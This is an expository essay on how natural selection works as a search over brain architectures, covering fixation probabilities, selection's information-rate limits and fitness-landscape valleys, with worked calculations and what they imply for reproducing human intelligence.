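# Evolutionary constraints on human intelligence: how evolution searches, what it builds on, and what this implies for reproducing intelligence

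## What does it mean to call evolution a search?

In evolution by natural selection, a population changes over generations because some inherited variants leave more offspring than others. Within the last billion years, this process has produced the first nervous systems, the brains of vertebrates and, a few hundred thousand years ago, the brain of modern humans. Biologists and computer scientists often describe evolution as a search through possible organisms, in which most candidates fail and each new round starts from the survivors. Intelligence here means the ability to learn, plan and solve unfamiliar problems.

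Evolution is severely limited as a way of designing brains. It can't look ahead, and every new brain is a slightly altered version of an old one. How did these limits shape human intelligence, and do they also apply to people trying to reproduce it? The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have both argued that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, human engineers can probably produce it too, and before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, reply that such arguments depend on how hard the search was and on how engineers compare with evolution. We need to know how the search works to judge either point.

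### One mutation, from embryo to population

In most mammals, the neurons of the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the brain, form before birth from progenitor cells. A progenitor can divide into two progenitors, which doubles their number, or into one progenitor and one neuron, which leaves the number of progenitors unchanged. A single progenitor that doubles five times and then makes neurons for ten rounds yields 32 × 10 = 320 neurons. Suppose a mutation adds a sixth doubling. The total would rise to 640, or to 64 × 9 = 576 if the extra doubling uses up one of the ten neuron-making rounds.

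Real cases come close to this. Neurons of the neocortex form over 9 or 10 days in a mouse and about 110 days in a human, according to *Length of the Neurogenic Period* (Stepien, Vaid and Huttner, 2021). The same paper compares inbred mouse strains whose pregnancies differ in length by a day or two for genetic reasons. Embryos in the strains with longer pregnancies made neurons for about a day longer and ended up with significantly more of them. The extra neurons were in the upper layers of the cortex, which form last. In *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* (2018), Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues put a gene that only humans carry into ferret embryos, which then had more dividing progenitors, a longer neuron-making period and more upper-layer neurons. These results make the change in the embryo plausible, but they don't show whether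 it would have helped any human ancestor, so the rest of the example is invented.

Suppose one animal carries the mutation. Its inherited DNA sequence is its genotype, and the body and behaviour that develop from it, including the enlarged cortex, are its phenotype. (*The Genotype/Phenotype Distinction* (Dietrich and DiMarco, 2026) allows that the hereditary material may also include some patterns of chemical modification of the DNA.) In 1970, the evolutionary geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents pass their advantage on. In the example, animals vary in how many cortical neurons they have, those with more find food a little more reliably and so raise more young, and the young inherit the mutation.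 The mutation becomes more common, and the cycle repeats in the changed population.

Fitness is the expected number of offspring an organism leaves, relative to others in its population. Strength and long life raise fitness only to the extent that they increase that number. *Evaluating the Adaptive Fitness of Circadian Clocks and their Evolution* gives the example of a mighty lion that rules his pride into old age but has zero fitness because he is sterile. If a mutation that lengthens the period during which cells divide spreads because it raises fitness, the longer period is an adaptation.

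Selection depends on when organisms reproduce as well as on how many young they leave. In one known counterexample to Lewontin's conditions, a variant leaves the same number of young as its rivals and spreads only because it does so in half the time. A variant whose brain takes longer to grow could lose to its rivals in the same way, by reproducing later.

One turn of the cycle fits into a formula. Let p be the share of the mutant version among all copies of the gene in the population, and q = 1 − p the share of the old version. Each animal has two copies. Write w₂, w₁ and w₀ for the fitness of animals with two, one or no mutant copies. In the next generation the mutant's share is

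p′ = (w₂p² + w₁pq) / (w₂p² + 2w₁pq + w₀q²).

If the mutation starts at a frequency of 1 per cent and each copy adds 1 per cent to an animal's offspring, its frequency in the next generation, p′, is about 1.01 per cent. The total change over many generations depends on the rate of change and the time available.

The formula leaves out luck. A flood may drown the few carriers of a useful mutation, or they may happen to have no young. Genetic drift is change in how common a variant is, caused by chance rather than by the variant's effect on fitness. Philosophers of biology still dispute its exact definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift*, though they seem to agree that it is a chance element in evolution. Drift can remove a useful mutation while it is still rare or make a useless one common.

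### Why the search is over architectures

The mutation in the example changes an instruction for growing a brain, rather than adding a skill or piece of knowledge. It therefore changes the architecture, which means the arrangement of parts and learning rules in a brain or program, as distinct from what it has learnt.

At least in large animals, the genome can hardly work at any other level, because it is too small to list every connection in the brain. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares the two sizes. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters and can hold at most about one gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with a thousand or more connections each, or some 10¹⁴ in all, and naming the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. A full wiring list would therefore need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The paper calls the genome six orders of magnitude too small;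 its own figures give a factor of roughly half a million, but the argument holds either way. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is an exception. It has only 302 neurons, and a table of every possible link between them takes about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold some 200 million. Its wiring is in fact nearly the same from one individual to the next.

So the human genome must hold rules that generate connections. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" lays out a grid of any size. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether short rules can also produce a useful artificial neural network. They trained a network with about 600,000 connection strengths to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a second network, with only about 2,000 adjustable numbers, to generate those strengths.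 A network built with the generated strengths recognised 94 per cent of unseen digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with about 98 per cent for the fully trained original.

The compressed rules did not make a better learner in general. When the task changed from digits to pictures of clothing, a network that started from the digit rules learned somewhat more slowly than one that started from random settings. Shuvaev and colleagues also found their rules by gradient descent, which calculates which way to adjust each number to reduce the error, and they do not present this method as a model of evolution. The experiment is good evidence that a compact set of rules can specify a competent network, but it gives no evidence that mutation and selection would find the rules.

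A developing nervous system first makes too many connections and then prunes the weaker ones, as *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) describes. The extra neurons in the running example could therefore connect to other neurons without a separate mutation for every link, and a change to one growth rule can still produce a working brain.

Zador describes evolution and learning as two nested loops. In the inner loop, an animal learns during its life, and what it learns is lost when it dies unless others pick it up by example. In the outer loop, populations change over generations, and each lifetime tests one genome's rules for growth and learning, including whatever the animal learns with them. The rat hippocampus, for example, contains place cells, neurons that become active when the animal enters a particular spot. Pups form a map from these cells the first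 time they explore an open space outside the nest. Each map is learned in the inner loop, using a map-making ability that evolved in the outer loop.

Evolved rules for wiring a brain can produce quite specific behaviours, as well as a general ability to learn. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and young mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Zador thinks most animal behaviour is innate in this way and that humans, with their long childhood, are the exception.

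### How it differs from an engineer's search

An engineer who wanted a cleverer animal would also try designs and keep the better ones. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) compares natural selection with a programmer who designs a mechanism of a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. The programmer can write one part to fit another that does not exist yet, but mutations arise without regard to later use. If extra neurons would help only in a larger skull, a mutation for a larger skull will not spread in preparation for them. A programmer can also learn from a single failed test or reuse a stranger's code, whereas foxes cannot acquire a new venom that evolves in snakes.

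Every intermediate form must also be able to survive and reproduce. An incomplete aircraft can stand in a hangar for years, but an ancestor with a partly modified brain had to feed itself and breed, as did its parents and its young. Interdependent parts therefore tend to evolve one at a time, each useful when it appears. In Yudkowsky's example, mutation B confers a 5 per cent advantage, but only on animals that also carry mutation A. While A is present in 1 per cent of the population, B's average advantage is 0.05 per cent, so B is unlikely to spread until A is common. Darwin's account of the eye fits this condition, since it runs from a light-sensitive patch through many small gains in sensitivity. Forms can survive and reproduce without being improvements, however, and drift can carry a population through forms slightly worse than the last. This is one possible way out of a local optimum,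 a design that every small change makes worse.

Most of the changes are small, and all of them start from what already exists. A genome of three billion letters has nine billion neighbours that differ from it by a single letter, since each letter has three alternatives. Larger mutations also happen, such as the duplication of a gene, but they copy or rearrange existing DNA. The biologist François Jacob likened the process to tinkering. In the running example, the new neurons likewise come from existing progenitors, which repeat the same procedure one more time.

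For this subject, the main difference between evolution and an engineer's search is what each selects for. An engineer can select for intelligence itself, whereas in nature intelligence spreads only where it raises fitness, and often it does not. Shulman and Bostrom list the usual drawbacks, higher energy use and slower maturation, and add that in a very deadly environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from what it learns. Much natural selection also acts on traits unrelated to brains, as in the ongoing competition between immune systems and parasites.

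Learning is risky because the learner has to stay alive while it is still incompetent. Shuvaev and colleagues capture this in a simple model, where an animal's chance of being alive at the next time step is its present chance multiplied by 1 − α(1 − c), with c being how well it performs a task at that age and α how much the task matters for survival. A beginner is therefore more likely to die at each step until it catches up. In their simulation, animals that performed well from the start completely replaced those that had to learn everything, within several dozen generations. Taken alone, the model would predict that no animal depends much on learning, and Shuvaev and colleagues grant that it does not explain why mammals are helpless for so long after birth. Zador argues that where conditions change within a single lifetime, instinct may never perform as well as learning can. A fruit-eating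 animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to discover for itself where the fruit grows.

### Does the word fit?

Evolution has no target, although the word "search" suggests someone looking for something. It does not measure brains against a standard of intelligence, so a lineage has not failed if its brains shrink because animals with smaller brains now leave more offspring. Darwin had similar trouble with the word "selection". Critics accused him of personifying nature, and from the fifth edition of the *Origin of Species* he added "the survival of the fittest" to the title of the chapter on natural selection, according to *The Basics of Evolution Strategies*.

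Evolution also has no fixed scale of better and worse. In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape, which assigns a fitness to every genotype and pictures the values as heights on a map of neighbouring genotypes. A population under selection tends to move uphill. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* that most of the theory assumes a static landscape, but in nature fitness changes with the weather, the food supply and the other species present. The extra neurons in the example might be worth having in a good decade but starve their carriers in a bad one. Even whether having more offspring makes an organism fitter can depend on its surroundings. *Values in evolutionary biology* cites Alex Rosenberg and Daniel McShea for the observation that the fittest are sometimes those who have fewer young in a harsh season and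 more in a lush one.

A variant's fitness can also depend on how common it is. If a variant does well only while it is rare, its advantage shrinks as it spreads, and it may settle at half the population. The formula above also allows selection to keep two versions of a gene indefinitely, which happens when animals with one mutant copy do better than those with two or none. In both cases evolution can end with two variants, neither of which displaces the other, so it is not much like an engineer's search.

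The comparison holds up better as a description of the mechanics. Evolution has a space of possible genotypes, a source of new candidates, a test, and a way of keeping the results. Zador compares it to a reinforcement algorithm, which adjusts behaviour according to a reward, with the number of progeny as the reward signal. None of this requires a goal, and it lets us measure how many candidates evolution tried and how large its steps were. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived on Earth. A stretch of DNA only 67 letters long has more than 10⁴⁰ possible versions, so evolution cannot have found the human genome, or any other, by trying sequences at random. It had to keep partial successes and vary them, which makes the outcome depend heavily on where each lineage started and how many generations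 it had.

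## How much can selection change in the time it has?

Suppose a mutation giving cortical progenitors a sixth doubling did help some human ancestor. It would still have affected later brains only if its first carriers were lucky enough to have offspring and the mutation then spread fast enough. A larger advantage makes both more likely. Geneticists measure the advantage by the selection coefficient, s, which is the proportional gain in fitness from one copy of the mutation. An s of 0.01 means 1 per cent more offspring.

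### Most useful mutations disappear

The mutation starts as a single copy in one animal. In a population of constant size, a gene copy leaves one copy in the next generation on average, so a copy with a 1 per cent advantage (s = 0.01) leaves an average of 1.01. If the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of counts of independent chance events, the probability of leaving no copies is e^(−1.01), or 36 per cent. For a mutation with no effect on fitness it is 37 per cent, so the advantage gives almost no protection against loss at first.

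Let P be the probability that the descendants of the first copy never die out. They die out only if every copy in the next generation founds a line that dies out, which for a Poisson distribution means

1 − P = e^(−(1 + s)P).

When s and P are small, the right-hand side is close to 1 − (1 + s)P + P²/2. Cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves sP = P²/2, so P = 2s. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage therefore has about a 2 per cent chance of spreading to the whole population, which means it has to arise about 50 times, on average, to spread once.

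Those 50 attempts can take a long time. A population of 10,000 animals has 20,000 copies of each gene. If a given letter of DNA mutates in one copy out of 100 million per generation, roughly the human rate, the mutation turns up once in 5,000 generations, and 50 occurrences take 250,000. But evolution seldom depends on one particular letter. If a hundred different mutations would lengthen the neuron-making period equally well, 50 occurrences take only 2,500 generations.

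### How long spreading takes

The formula for p′ becomes very simple if every copy of the mutation multiplies fitness by 1 + s. The ratio of mutant to old copies, p/q, then grows by exactly the factor 1 + s in each generation. It starts near 1/N, where N is the number of animals, and the mutation has all but taken over when the ratio is near N. The ratio has to grow N²-fold, and since 1 + s is close to e^s, this takes

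t ≈ ln(N²)/s = 2 ln(N)/s generations.

For a population of N = 10,000 and an advantage of s = 0.01, t is about 1,840 generations, or 46,000 years at 25 years each. Starting from one copy in 20,000 instead raises this only to about 1,980 generations. Population size matters far less than the advantage because t depends only on its logarithm. A population a hundred times larger makes t one and a half times as long, while an advantage a tenth as large makes it ten times as long.

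*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) gives similar figures. A mutation with a 0.1 per cent advantage takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to go from 0.01 to 50 per cent of the population, and one with a 10 per cent advantage takes 92 generations. The paper describes the mutation as recessive, meaning it affects only animals with two copies, but the figures fit additive selection, where each copy adds the same advantage. For a 0.1 per cent advantage, additive selection takes ln(9,999)/0.001, or about 9,210, generations. A recessive mutation would spread much more slowly at first, because at a frequency of 0.01 per cent only one animal in 100 million has two copies. It would need about 10 million generations to reach 50 per cent by selection alone.

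Some real advantages are large. The ability to digest milk in adulthood has spread within the last 5,000 to 10,000 years, or 200 to 400 generations, in populations that keep dairy animals. A rise in frequency from 0.01 to 50 per cent in that time takes an s of roughly 2 to 5 per cent. But a review that Bostrom and Sandberg cite found that selection pushing a trait in one direction is fairly weak in most species and for most traits. It also found that differences in survival cause weaker selection than differences in mating success.

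### Advantages too small to matter

P = 2s fails when s is tiny, because even a useless mutation sometimes spreads to every animal by genetic drift. If the 20,000 copies of a gene are all equally good, each has the same chance of being the ancestor of all later copies. That chance is 1/(2N), or 0.005 per cent. A formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura covers useful and useless mutations alike:

P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

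In a population of N = 10,000, a mutation that raises fitness by 1 per cent (s = 0.01) has a 2 per cent chance of spreading to everyone, about 400 times the chance of a neutral mutation, which has no effect on fitness. If the advantage is only 1/(2N), or 0.005 per cent, the chance is a little more than double that of a neutral mutation. With a tenth of that advantage, it is only 10 per cent higher than a neutral mutation's. Drift can also spread harmful mutations. One that lowers fitness by 0.005 per cent still spreads to everyone about a third as often as a neutral one.

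For drift, N is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which drift would be as strong as in the real one. It is usually well below the head count, because some animals leave far more young than others and the effects of a population crash last for many generations. A common estimate for the human line is about 10,000. In a population of that effective size, selection hardly affects a single brain-improving mutation if its benefit is less than one extra child in 20,000. In a species with an effective size of a million, selection can act on advantages a hundred times smaller.

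### The cost of replacing genes

Many mutations can spread at the same time, so we can't work out how much selection can change in total from the time one mutation needs. Deaths also limit selection, because for a new version of a gene to replace an old one, animals with the old version must die early or leave fewer young. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane found that the number of these selective deaths does not depend on how strong selection is (de Vladar and Barton, 2011, *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*).

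This is easy to check in a model where each animal has one copy of the gene. In one generation, a share sq of the population dies for carrying the old version, and the mutation's frequency, p, rises by spq. Dividing the deaths by the rise cancels s and leaves 1/p deaths for each unit of increase. Adding these up from a starting frequency p₀ to 1 gives ln(1/p₀). For p₀ = 1/10,000, the deaths come to 9.2 times the population, whether the mutation takes a thousand generations to spread or a hundred thousand.

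Kimura pointed out in 1961 that this cost equals the information the population gains. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives. If half of each generation dies before breeding, and all those that die have the old version, the mutation's share doubles each generation and the population gains one bit. Spreading from 1 in 10,000 animals to all of them takes log₂ 10,000, or 13.3, doublings, so the population gains 13.3 bits. Kimura took one bit per generation as the maximum for a population able to double in each generation.

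Species that have more young can lose more of them. In *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky gives the example of two parents who have 16 children, of whom only 2 can survive to breed. Selection then halves the number of possibilities three times, which is 3 bits.

The neuroscience researcher Robert Worden published a limit of the same form in 1995, and restates and defends it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022). If a mating pair has b offspring on average, the long-term gain is at most about log₂(b/2) bits per generation, which is 1 bit for b = 4. Worden counts only information that appears in bodies or behaviour. A species whose eyes are half blue and half brown gains one bit when all its members come to have blue eyes. It also gains one bit if the spread of body weights halves, from 10 kilograms either side of the average to 5. The limit applies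 to all traits combined, including immune systems and limbs, so he expects the brain to gain less than one bit per generation.

He illustrates the slowness with a hypothetical organ that needs 40 bits of new design and raises fitness by 20 per cent. Chance would produce all 40 bits in only one animal in 10¹², so the organ has to evolve in stages, say ten of 4 bits each, with a 2 per cent advantage at every stage. One animal in 16 has the right 4 bits by luck, and this type takes about 130 generations to make up half the population. Ten stages therefore take about 1,300 generations, a rate of about 0.03 bits per generation. This assumes that each stage must be mostly complete before the next can begin.

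### Does sex lift the limit?

In an asexual population, two useful mutations that arise in different animals compete, because no descendant can have both unless one of them happens again. Sexual reproduction can combine them in one animal. The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that this enormously raises the limit on how much selection can change in a given time.

In his model a genome is a row of G sites, each in a good or a bad state, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles by breeding and then loses its less fit half. It gains roughly one bit per generation without sex and on the order of √G bits with it. If the genomes start out random, the number of good sites averages G/2 with a standard deviation of √G/2, and removing the less fit half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G. Breeding then shuffles the survivors' sites among their offspring,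 which restores most of the variation, so the next cull can raise the average by nearly as much. For 10⁸ sites the gain is about 4,000 good sites in one generation. De Vladar and Barton likewise report square-root growth for sexual populations and one unit per generation for asexual ones when selection removes everything below a sharp cut-off.

Worden considers MacKay's model irrelevant to real organisms. His main complaint is that it treats fitness as a sum, while he argues that fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. A protein works only if its chain of amino acids folds correctly, and a cell's energy supply depends on every enzyme in a series working. Brains need nerve cells of each type to connect to certain other types and avoid the rest. He also objects that MacKay measures information by counting good sites in the genome, because this count need not match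 any information in the body.

The objection is strong for mutations that break something, but much weaker for mutations that adjust something slightly. Whether a protein folds at all may depend on a few sites in an all-or-nothing way, but a difference of a few per cent in how much of it a cell makes does not. If each of k sites multiplies fitness by 1.0001, the total is 1.0001^k, which is close to 1 + 0.0001k when k is small, and its logarithm is a sum for any k. A more serious problem is that the speed comes from variation that is already there, and MacKay starts with both states present at every site. If only one site in a thousand varied, the number of varying sites would fall from 10⁸ to 10⁵, and √G from 10,000 to about 300.

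Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, describe a model in which changing any site alters the effect of every other. This is the opposite extreme from MacKay's model. A population that starts from a random genome of L sites accumulates only about ln(3L − 1) useful mutations, or about 17 for 5 million sites, before it reaches a local optimum and stops. Any further single change would be harmful, so a biologist who counted two bits for each site under selection would credit the genome with 10 million bits of adaptation, even though nearly all of its sequence is still random. Real genomes lie somewhere between this model and one in which the effects of sites simply add up, but nobody has measured where.

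### Small effects at many sites

A more general bound comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. Imagine evolution starting many times from the same population, in half of the cases with selection and in the other half with only mutation, drift and inheritance. Let ψ be the probability that a population ends in a given state with selection, and φ the probability without it, where a state is a list of how common each genotype is. The information due to selection is

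D = Σ ψ log₂(ψ/φ),

summed over all possible states. D is zero if selection makes no difference and grows as selection makes otherwise improbable populations likely. Hledík and colleagues prove that its increase in one generation, ΔD, obeys

ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩.

Here N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones if selection acts on both parents. C is the cost of selection, Σ x w log₂ w, where x is a genotype's share of the population and w is its fitness divided by the population average. The angle brackets denote an average over all the states the population might be in. If every animal is equally fit, C is zero. If half of them leave no young and the rest leave twice the average, C is 1 bit.

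This bound differs from the older ones by the factor N. Suppose selection is so strong that only carriers of a new mutation breed, and the mutation takes over in one generation. The information gained then equals the cost, as in Kimura's calculation. But most of that selection changes how the mutation spreads, and only its final success adds information. A very weak advantage only raises the odds of an outcome that drift could have produced anyway, and Hledík and colleagues find that it can yield up to N bits per unit of cost.

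That is consistent with the drift limit, because such weak selection has almost no effect on a single mutation but can still move a trait that depends on many sites. In one of their simulations, a population of only 40 organisms has 1,000 sites, and the good version of each site gives an advantage of 1 per cent, which is weak in so small a population. Selection makes the good version only moderately more common than chance would, so each site holds about 0.09 bits. Together the sites hold 88 bits, enough to shift the trait far from where it would be without selection, and maintaining that information takes only 0.0012 bits per generation. Studies that compare the DNA of many individuals have found that traits that depend on many sites are common.

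Their definition of information also answers a question that Worden raises against MacKay, which is how a complex 40-bit trait could evolve in a single generation. No such trait evolves that fast. In the model with 10⁸ sites, the 4,000 extra good sites of the first generation are spread thinly, and the frequency of each good version rises only from 50 to 50.004 per cent. Applied to individual genomes, the same definition gives only about half a bit for this change. If the trend continues for 1,000 generations, each good version reaches 54 per cent and the total is about 460,000 bits. The gain per generation grows because information increases with the square of the shift in frequency.

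The new bound and the older figures measure different things, so the new bound does not directly correct the older ones. D describes whole populations, including how much variation they keep. The corresponding figure for a single animal's genome can be no larger than D, and the figure for its body and behaviour, which is closest to what Worden counts, can be no larger than the figure for the genome. In the long run kN⟨C⟩ is therefore an upper bound on all three, but a species could gain a lot of information at the population level and very little in the design of its brain.

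### The human case

If the human and chimpanzee lines separated 6.5 million years ago, which is 260,000 generations of 25 years, the limits differ by a factor of several hundred or more.

| Model | Bits per generation | Total over 260,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| One-bit limit (Kimura, Worden) | 1 | 260,000 bits, or about 32 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues, with N = 10,000, k = 2 and ⟨C⟩ = 0.03 | at most 600 | at most 156 million bits, or about 20 megabytes |
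| MacKay, with 10⁸ sites | about 10,000 | no effective limit |

In MacKay's model, the limit doesn't constrain selection, which could set all 10⁸ sites within roughly 10,000 generations. The middle row uses the values Hledík and colleagues chose for their human example. By the paper's formulas, ⟨C⟩ = 0.03 corresponds to fitness varying by about 20 per cent around the average. They calculate that a million generations at this rate would allow 600 million bits, a tenth of what the human genome could hold. They add that this probably didn't happen, because some selection was strong and inefficient and some was later reversed.

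Worden draws much firmer conclusions from the one-bit limit. He allows brains a tenth of a bit per generation, which gives 10 million bits of design over half a billion years, or some 100 million generations. The human brain grew rapidly only in the last 2 million years, so he concludes that humans share about 99 per cent of their brain design with other primates and that the extra size mostly means more of the same circuits. He counts 2 million years as 10,000 generations. At 25 years per generation it would be 80,000, but the correction doesn't change his conclusion. He assumes both the limit and the brain's share of it here, and he concedes that his 1995 mathematics was not rigorous.

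In one application, Worden's own figures don't support his conclusion. The linguist Noam Chomsky and several colleagues have proposed that language arose from a single recent change that let people combine words into larger and larger phrases. Worden supposes that the change needed 24 bits and arose in a breeding population of about 2¹³ people. The chance of it appearing in any one generation is then 2¹³ × 2⁻²⁴, or about one in 2,000, and he dismisses the proposal as too improbable. But there are 4,000 generations in 100,000 years, enough for the change to appear about twice, although it would probably have disappeared again unless its advantage was large.

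The 32 kilobytes therefore can't be used as an upper limit on what changed in human brains. Even if it were a limit, it would not be a trivial amount. At 13.3 bits per mutation, it would be enough for nearly 20,000 new mutations to spread from one copy to the whole population. Shuvaev and colleagues generated a working digit-recognising network from rules with about 2,000 adjustable numbers, which would fit into 4 kilobytes at 16 bits each.

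Under all of these models, however, selection can change more when mutations can spread at the same time. If each useful mutation helped only once the previous one was common, and each took 1,840 generations to spread, only about 140 could spread in 260,000 generations, even with no wait for mutations to arise. Thousands of independent adjustments to the timing of growth or the number of cells could spread together in the same period, with or without MacKay's assumptions. A large new brain mechanism whose many parts work only in combination is therefore much less likely to have evolved since the split than extensive retuning of a brain that already worked.

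## Can evolution leave a good design for a better one?

The waiting times so far are for mutations that help as soon as they appear. Some improvements need two changes that each do harm alone, and selection tends to remove the first before the second arrives. A population in this position is at a local optimum. Whether human ancestors were ever stuck at one depends on how common local optima are and how hard they are to leave.

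### Two changes that help only together

Suppose one mutation causes the sixth doubling of cortical progenitors, and a second improves the blood supply to the brain. The extra neurons starve the animal without the better blood supply, which is a waste without the extra neurons. An animal with neither mutation has a fitness of 1.00, one with either mutation alone has 0.98, and one with both has 1.05. Geneticists call it sign epistasis when a mutation helps or harms depending on which other mutations are present. Here it is reciprocal, because each mutation is harmful without the other and helpful with it.

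In a large population, the second mutation usually has to occur in one of the few animals that carry the first, before their line dies out. Let N be the population size, so there are 2N copies of each gene, and let μ be the chance per generation that a given letter in one copy mutates. One mutation alone reduces fitness by δ, and both together increase it by s. Assume for now that the two mutations lie close together on the same chromosome.

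The first mutation appears in 2N × μ new copies per generation. Each of these leaves 1 − δ copies on average in the next generation, (1 − δ)² in the one after, and so on, which adds up to 1/δ copies before the line ends. Every copy has a chance μ of gaining the second mutation, so a line produces a double mutant with a probability of about μ/δ. The double mutant survives its risky first generations with probability 2s, as for any useful mutation. The number of crossings per generation is therefore

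2N × μ × (μ/δ) × 2s.

For N = 10,000, μ = 10⁻⁸, δ = 0.02 and s = 0.05, the rate is 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.1 = 10⁻¹¹ per generation, or one crossing every 100 billion generations. At 25 years per generation, that is 2.5 trillion years. The formula assumes the two mutations occur in a fixed order, and allowing either to come first would only halve the wait.

Bacteria make the crossing sooner, but mostly because they breed faster. *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues, 2023) uses an effective population size of 100 million for the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and a mutation rate of 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per letter. A bacterium has one copy of each gene, so there are 5,000 times as many copies as in the animal population. However, the mutation rate is 45 times lower, and the formula multiplies by it twice, which cuts the gain by a factor of about 2,000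 (45 × 45). The remaining gain is a factor of about 2.4, or one crossing in about 40 billion generations. At one generation a day, that is about 110 million years.

These figures are for one pair of letters. If a million different pairs offered the same kind of gain, a population of 10,000 animals would cross one of these valleys about every 100,000 generations. Nobody knows how many such pairs a genome contains. Wider valleys take far longer to cross, because each additional harmful step multiplies the wait by δ/μ, or two million.

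### Blocked routes in real proteins

Biologists can look for valleys directly by building every combination of a few mutations. *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins* (Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues, 2006) did this for the 32 combinations of five mutations in beta-lactamase, an enzyme that protects bacteria from certain antibiotics. Together the five mutations raise resistance about 100,000-fold, and they can accumulate in 120 different orders. Resistance rose at every step in only 18 of these orders. Four of the five mutations failed to raise resistance in some combinations, and many of those 18 orders were very unlikely. Weinreich and colleagues concluded that protein evolution may be largely repeatable.

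A population needs only one open route to the best enzyme, and here there were 18. So the fact that 85 per cent of the orders are blocked does not mean that a population has an 85 per cent chance of getting stuck. The count also leaves out roundabout routes, in which a mutation appears and later disappears.

Papkou and colleagues mapped a much larger area. They varied nine letters of the *E. coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that the bacterium needs and that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. Nine letters give 4⁹ = 262,144 variants. They grew nearly all of them together in a low dose of the drug and used DNA sequencing to see which became more common. The 135,178 variants that they analysed as a connected landscape had 514 peaks, about as many as random fitness values would produce. At 408 of these peaks, the bacteria were less fit than bacteria with the ordinary enzyme.

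Yet 76.5 per cent of a million simulated climbs from random starting points ended on one of the 74 high peaks, usually after five or six mutations. In more detailed simulations with whole populations of competing bacteria, 73 per cent reached a high peak. A thousand climbs from the same starting variant typically ended on some 30 different high peaks, so the climbs were not repeatable in the way the beta-lactamase result suggested.

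Papkou and colleagues warn against generalising from nine letters of one gene. The climb was probably easier in this gene because nearly all working variants have one of two similar amino acids at one position in the enzyme. Acquiring either one brings a large gain and leads into the region where all the high peaks lie, and 78 per cent of the successful climbs began with this step.

### Why the number of peaks is a poor guide

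The DHFR landscape has hundreds of low peaks, but they trapped fairly few populations because few uphill paths led to them. The median low peak could be reached uphill from only 28 variants, while the median high peak could be reached from 93,597, or 69 per cent of the total. The average variant had about 1,200 shortest uphill paths to high peaks and about two to low ones.

Srivastava and colleagues explain in their review that mathematical models show the same mismatch. The most rugged model gives every genotype a random fitness, unrelated to that of its neighbours. If the sequence is long and each site has four possible letters, an average of about 53 per cent of all genotypes still have an uphill path to a given peak. Another model, in which each site's effect depends on a few other sites, has fewer peaks, but the chance that an uphill path connects two distant genotypes falls towards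 zero as the genome grows. A few interacting sites can create a valley whatever the rest of the genome looks like, and that valley blocks every long route that has to cross it.

An open path is also no guarantee that a population will take it. In the random model, for example, Peck and Waxman's population soon reached a local optimum and stopped. Uphill paths to much higher peaks probably existed at the start, but selection can't tell which of the helpful mutations on offer leads furthest. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose to measure the outcome itself. Their measure is

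R = 1 − Σ P × f,

where P is the probability that a population ends on a given peak, f is that peak's fitness as a share of the highest peak's, and the sum runs over all peaks. R is close to zero if populations nearly always end up high, however many low peaks there are.

### Ways off a local optimum

Sewall Wright argued in 1932 that drift and migration were crucial for leaving low peaks. Kimura's formula shows that drift can help in small groups. A mutation that lowers fitness by 2 per cent has a chance of about 10⁻³⁴⁹ of spreading to everyone in a population of 10,000, but about one in 1,300 in an isolated group of 50. If the 10,000 animals lived as 200 such groups, one group would cross the valley in the example about every 10 million generations. That is still slow, but roughly 10,000 times faster than in the undivided population. The groups would also collect harmful mutations elsewhere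 in their genomes, and migrants would have to carry the better design to the rest of the species.

A very shallow fitness valley is hardly an obstacle. If the first mutation has no effect on fitness, drift spreads it to the whole population about once in 100 million generations, and the second then takes only about 50,000 more generations to appear and escape early loss. Many mutations are close to neutral because different sequences can produce the same molecule or body part. A population can drift through these equivalent genotypes and come within one mutation of designs that were previously out of reach, but it can also drift among them for a very long time without finding a mutation that leads to a better design.

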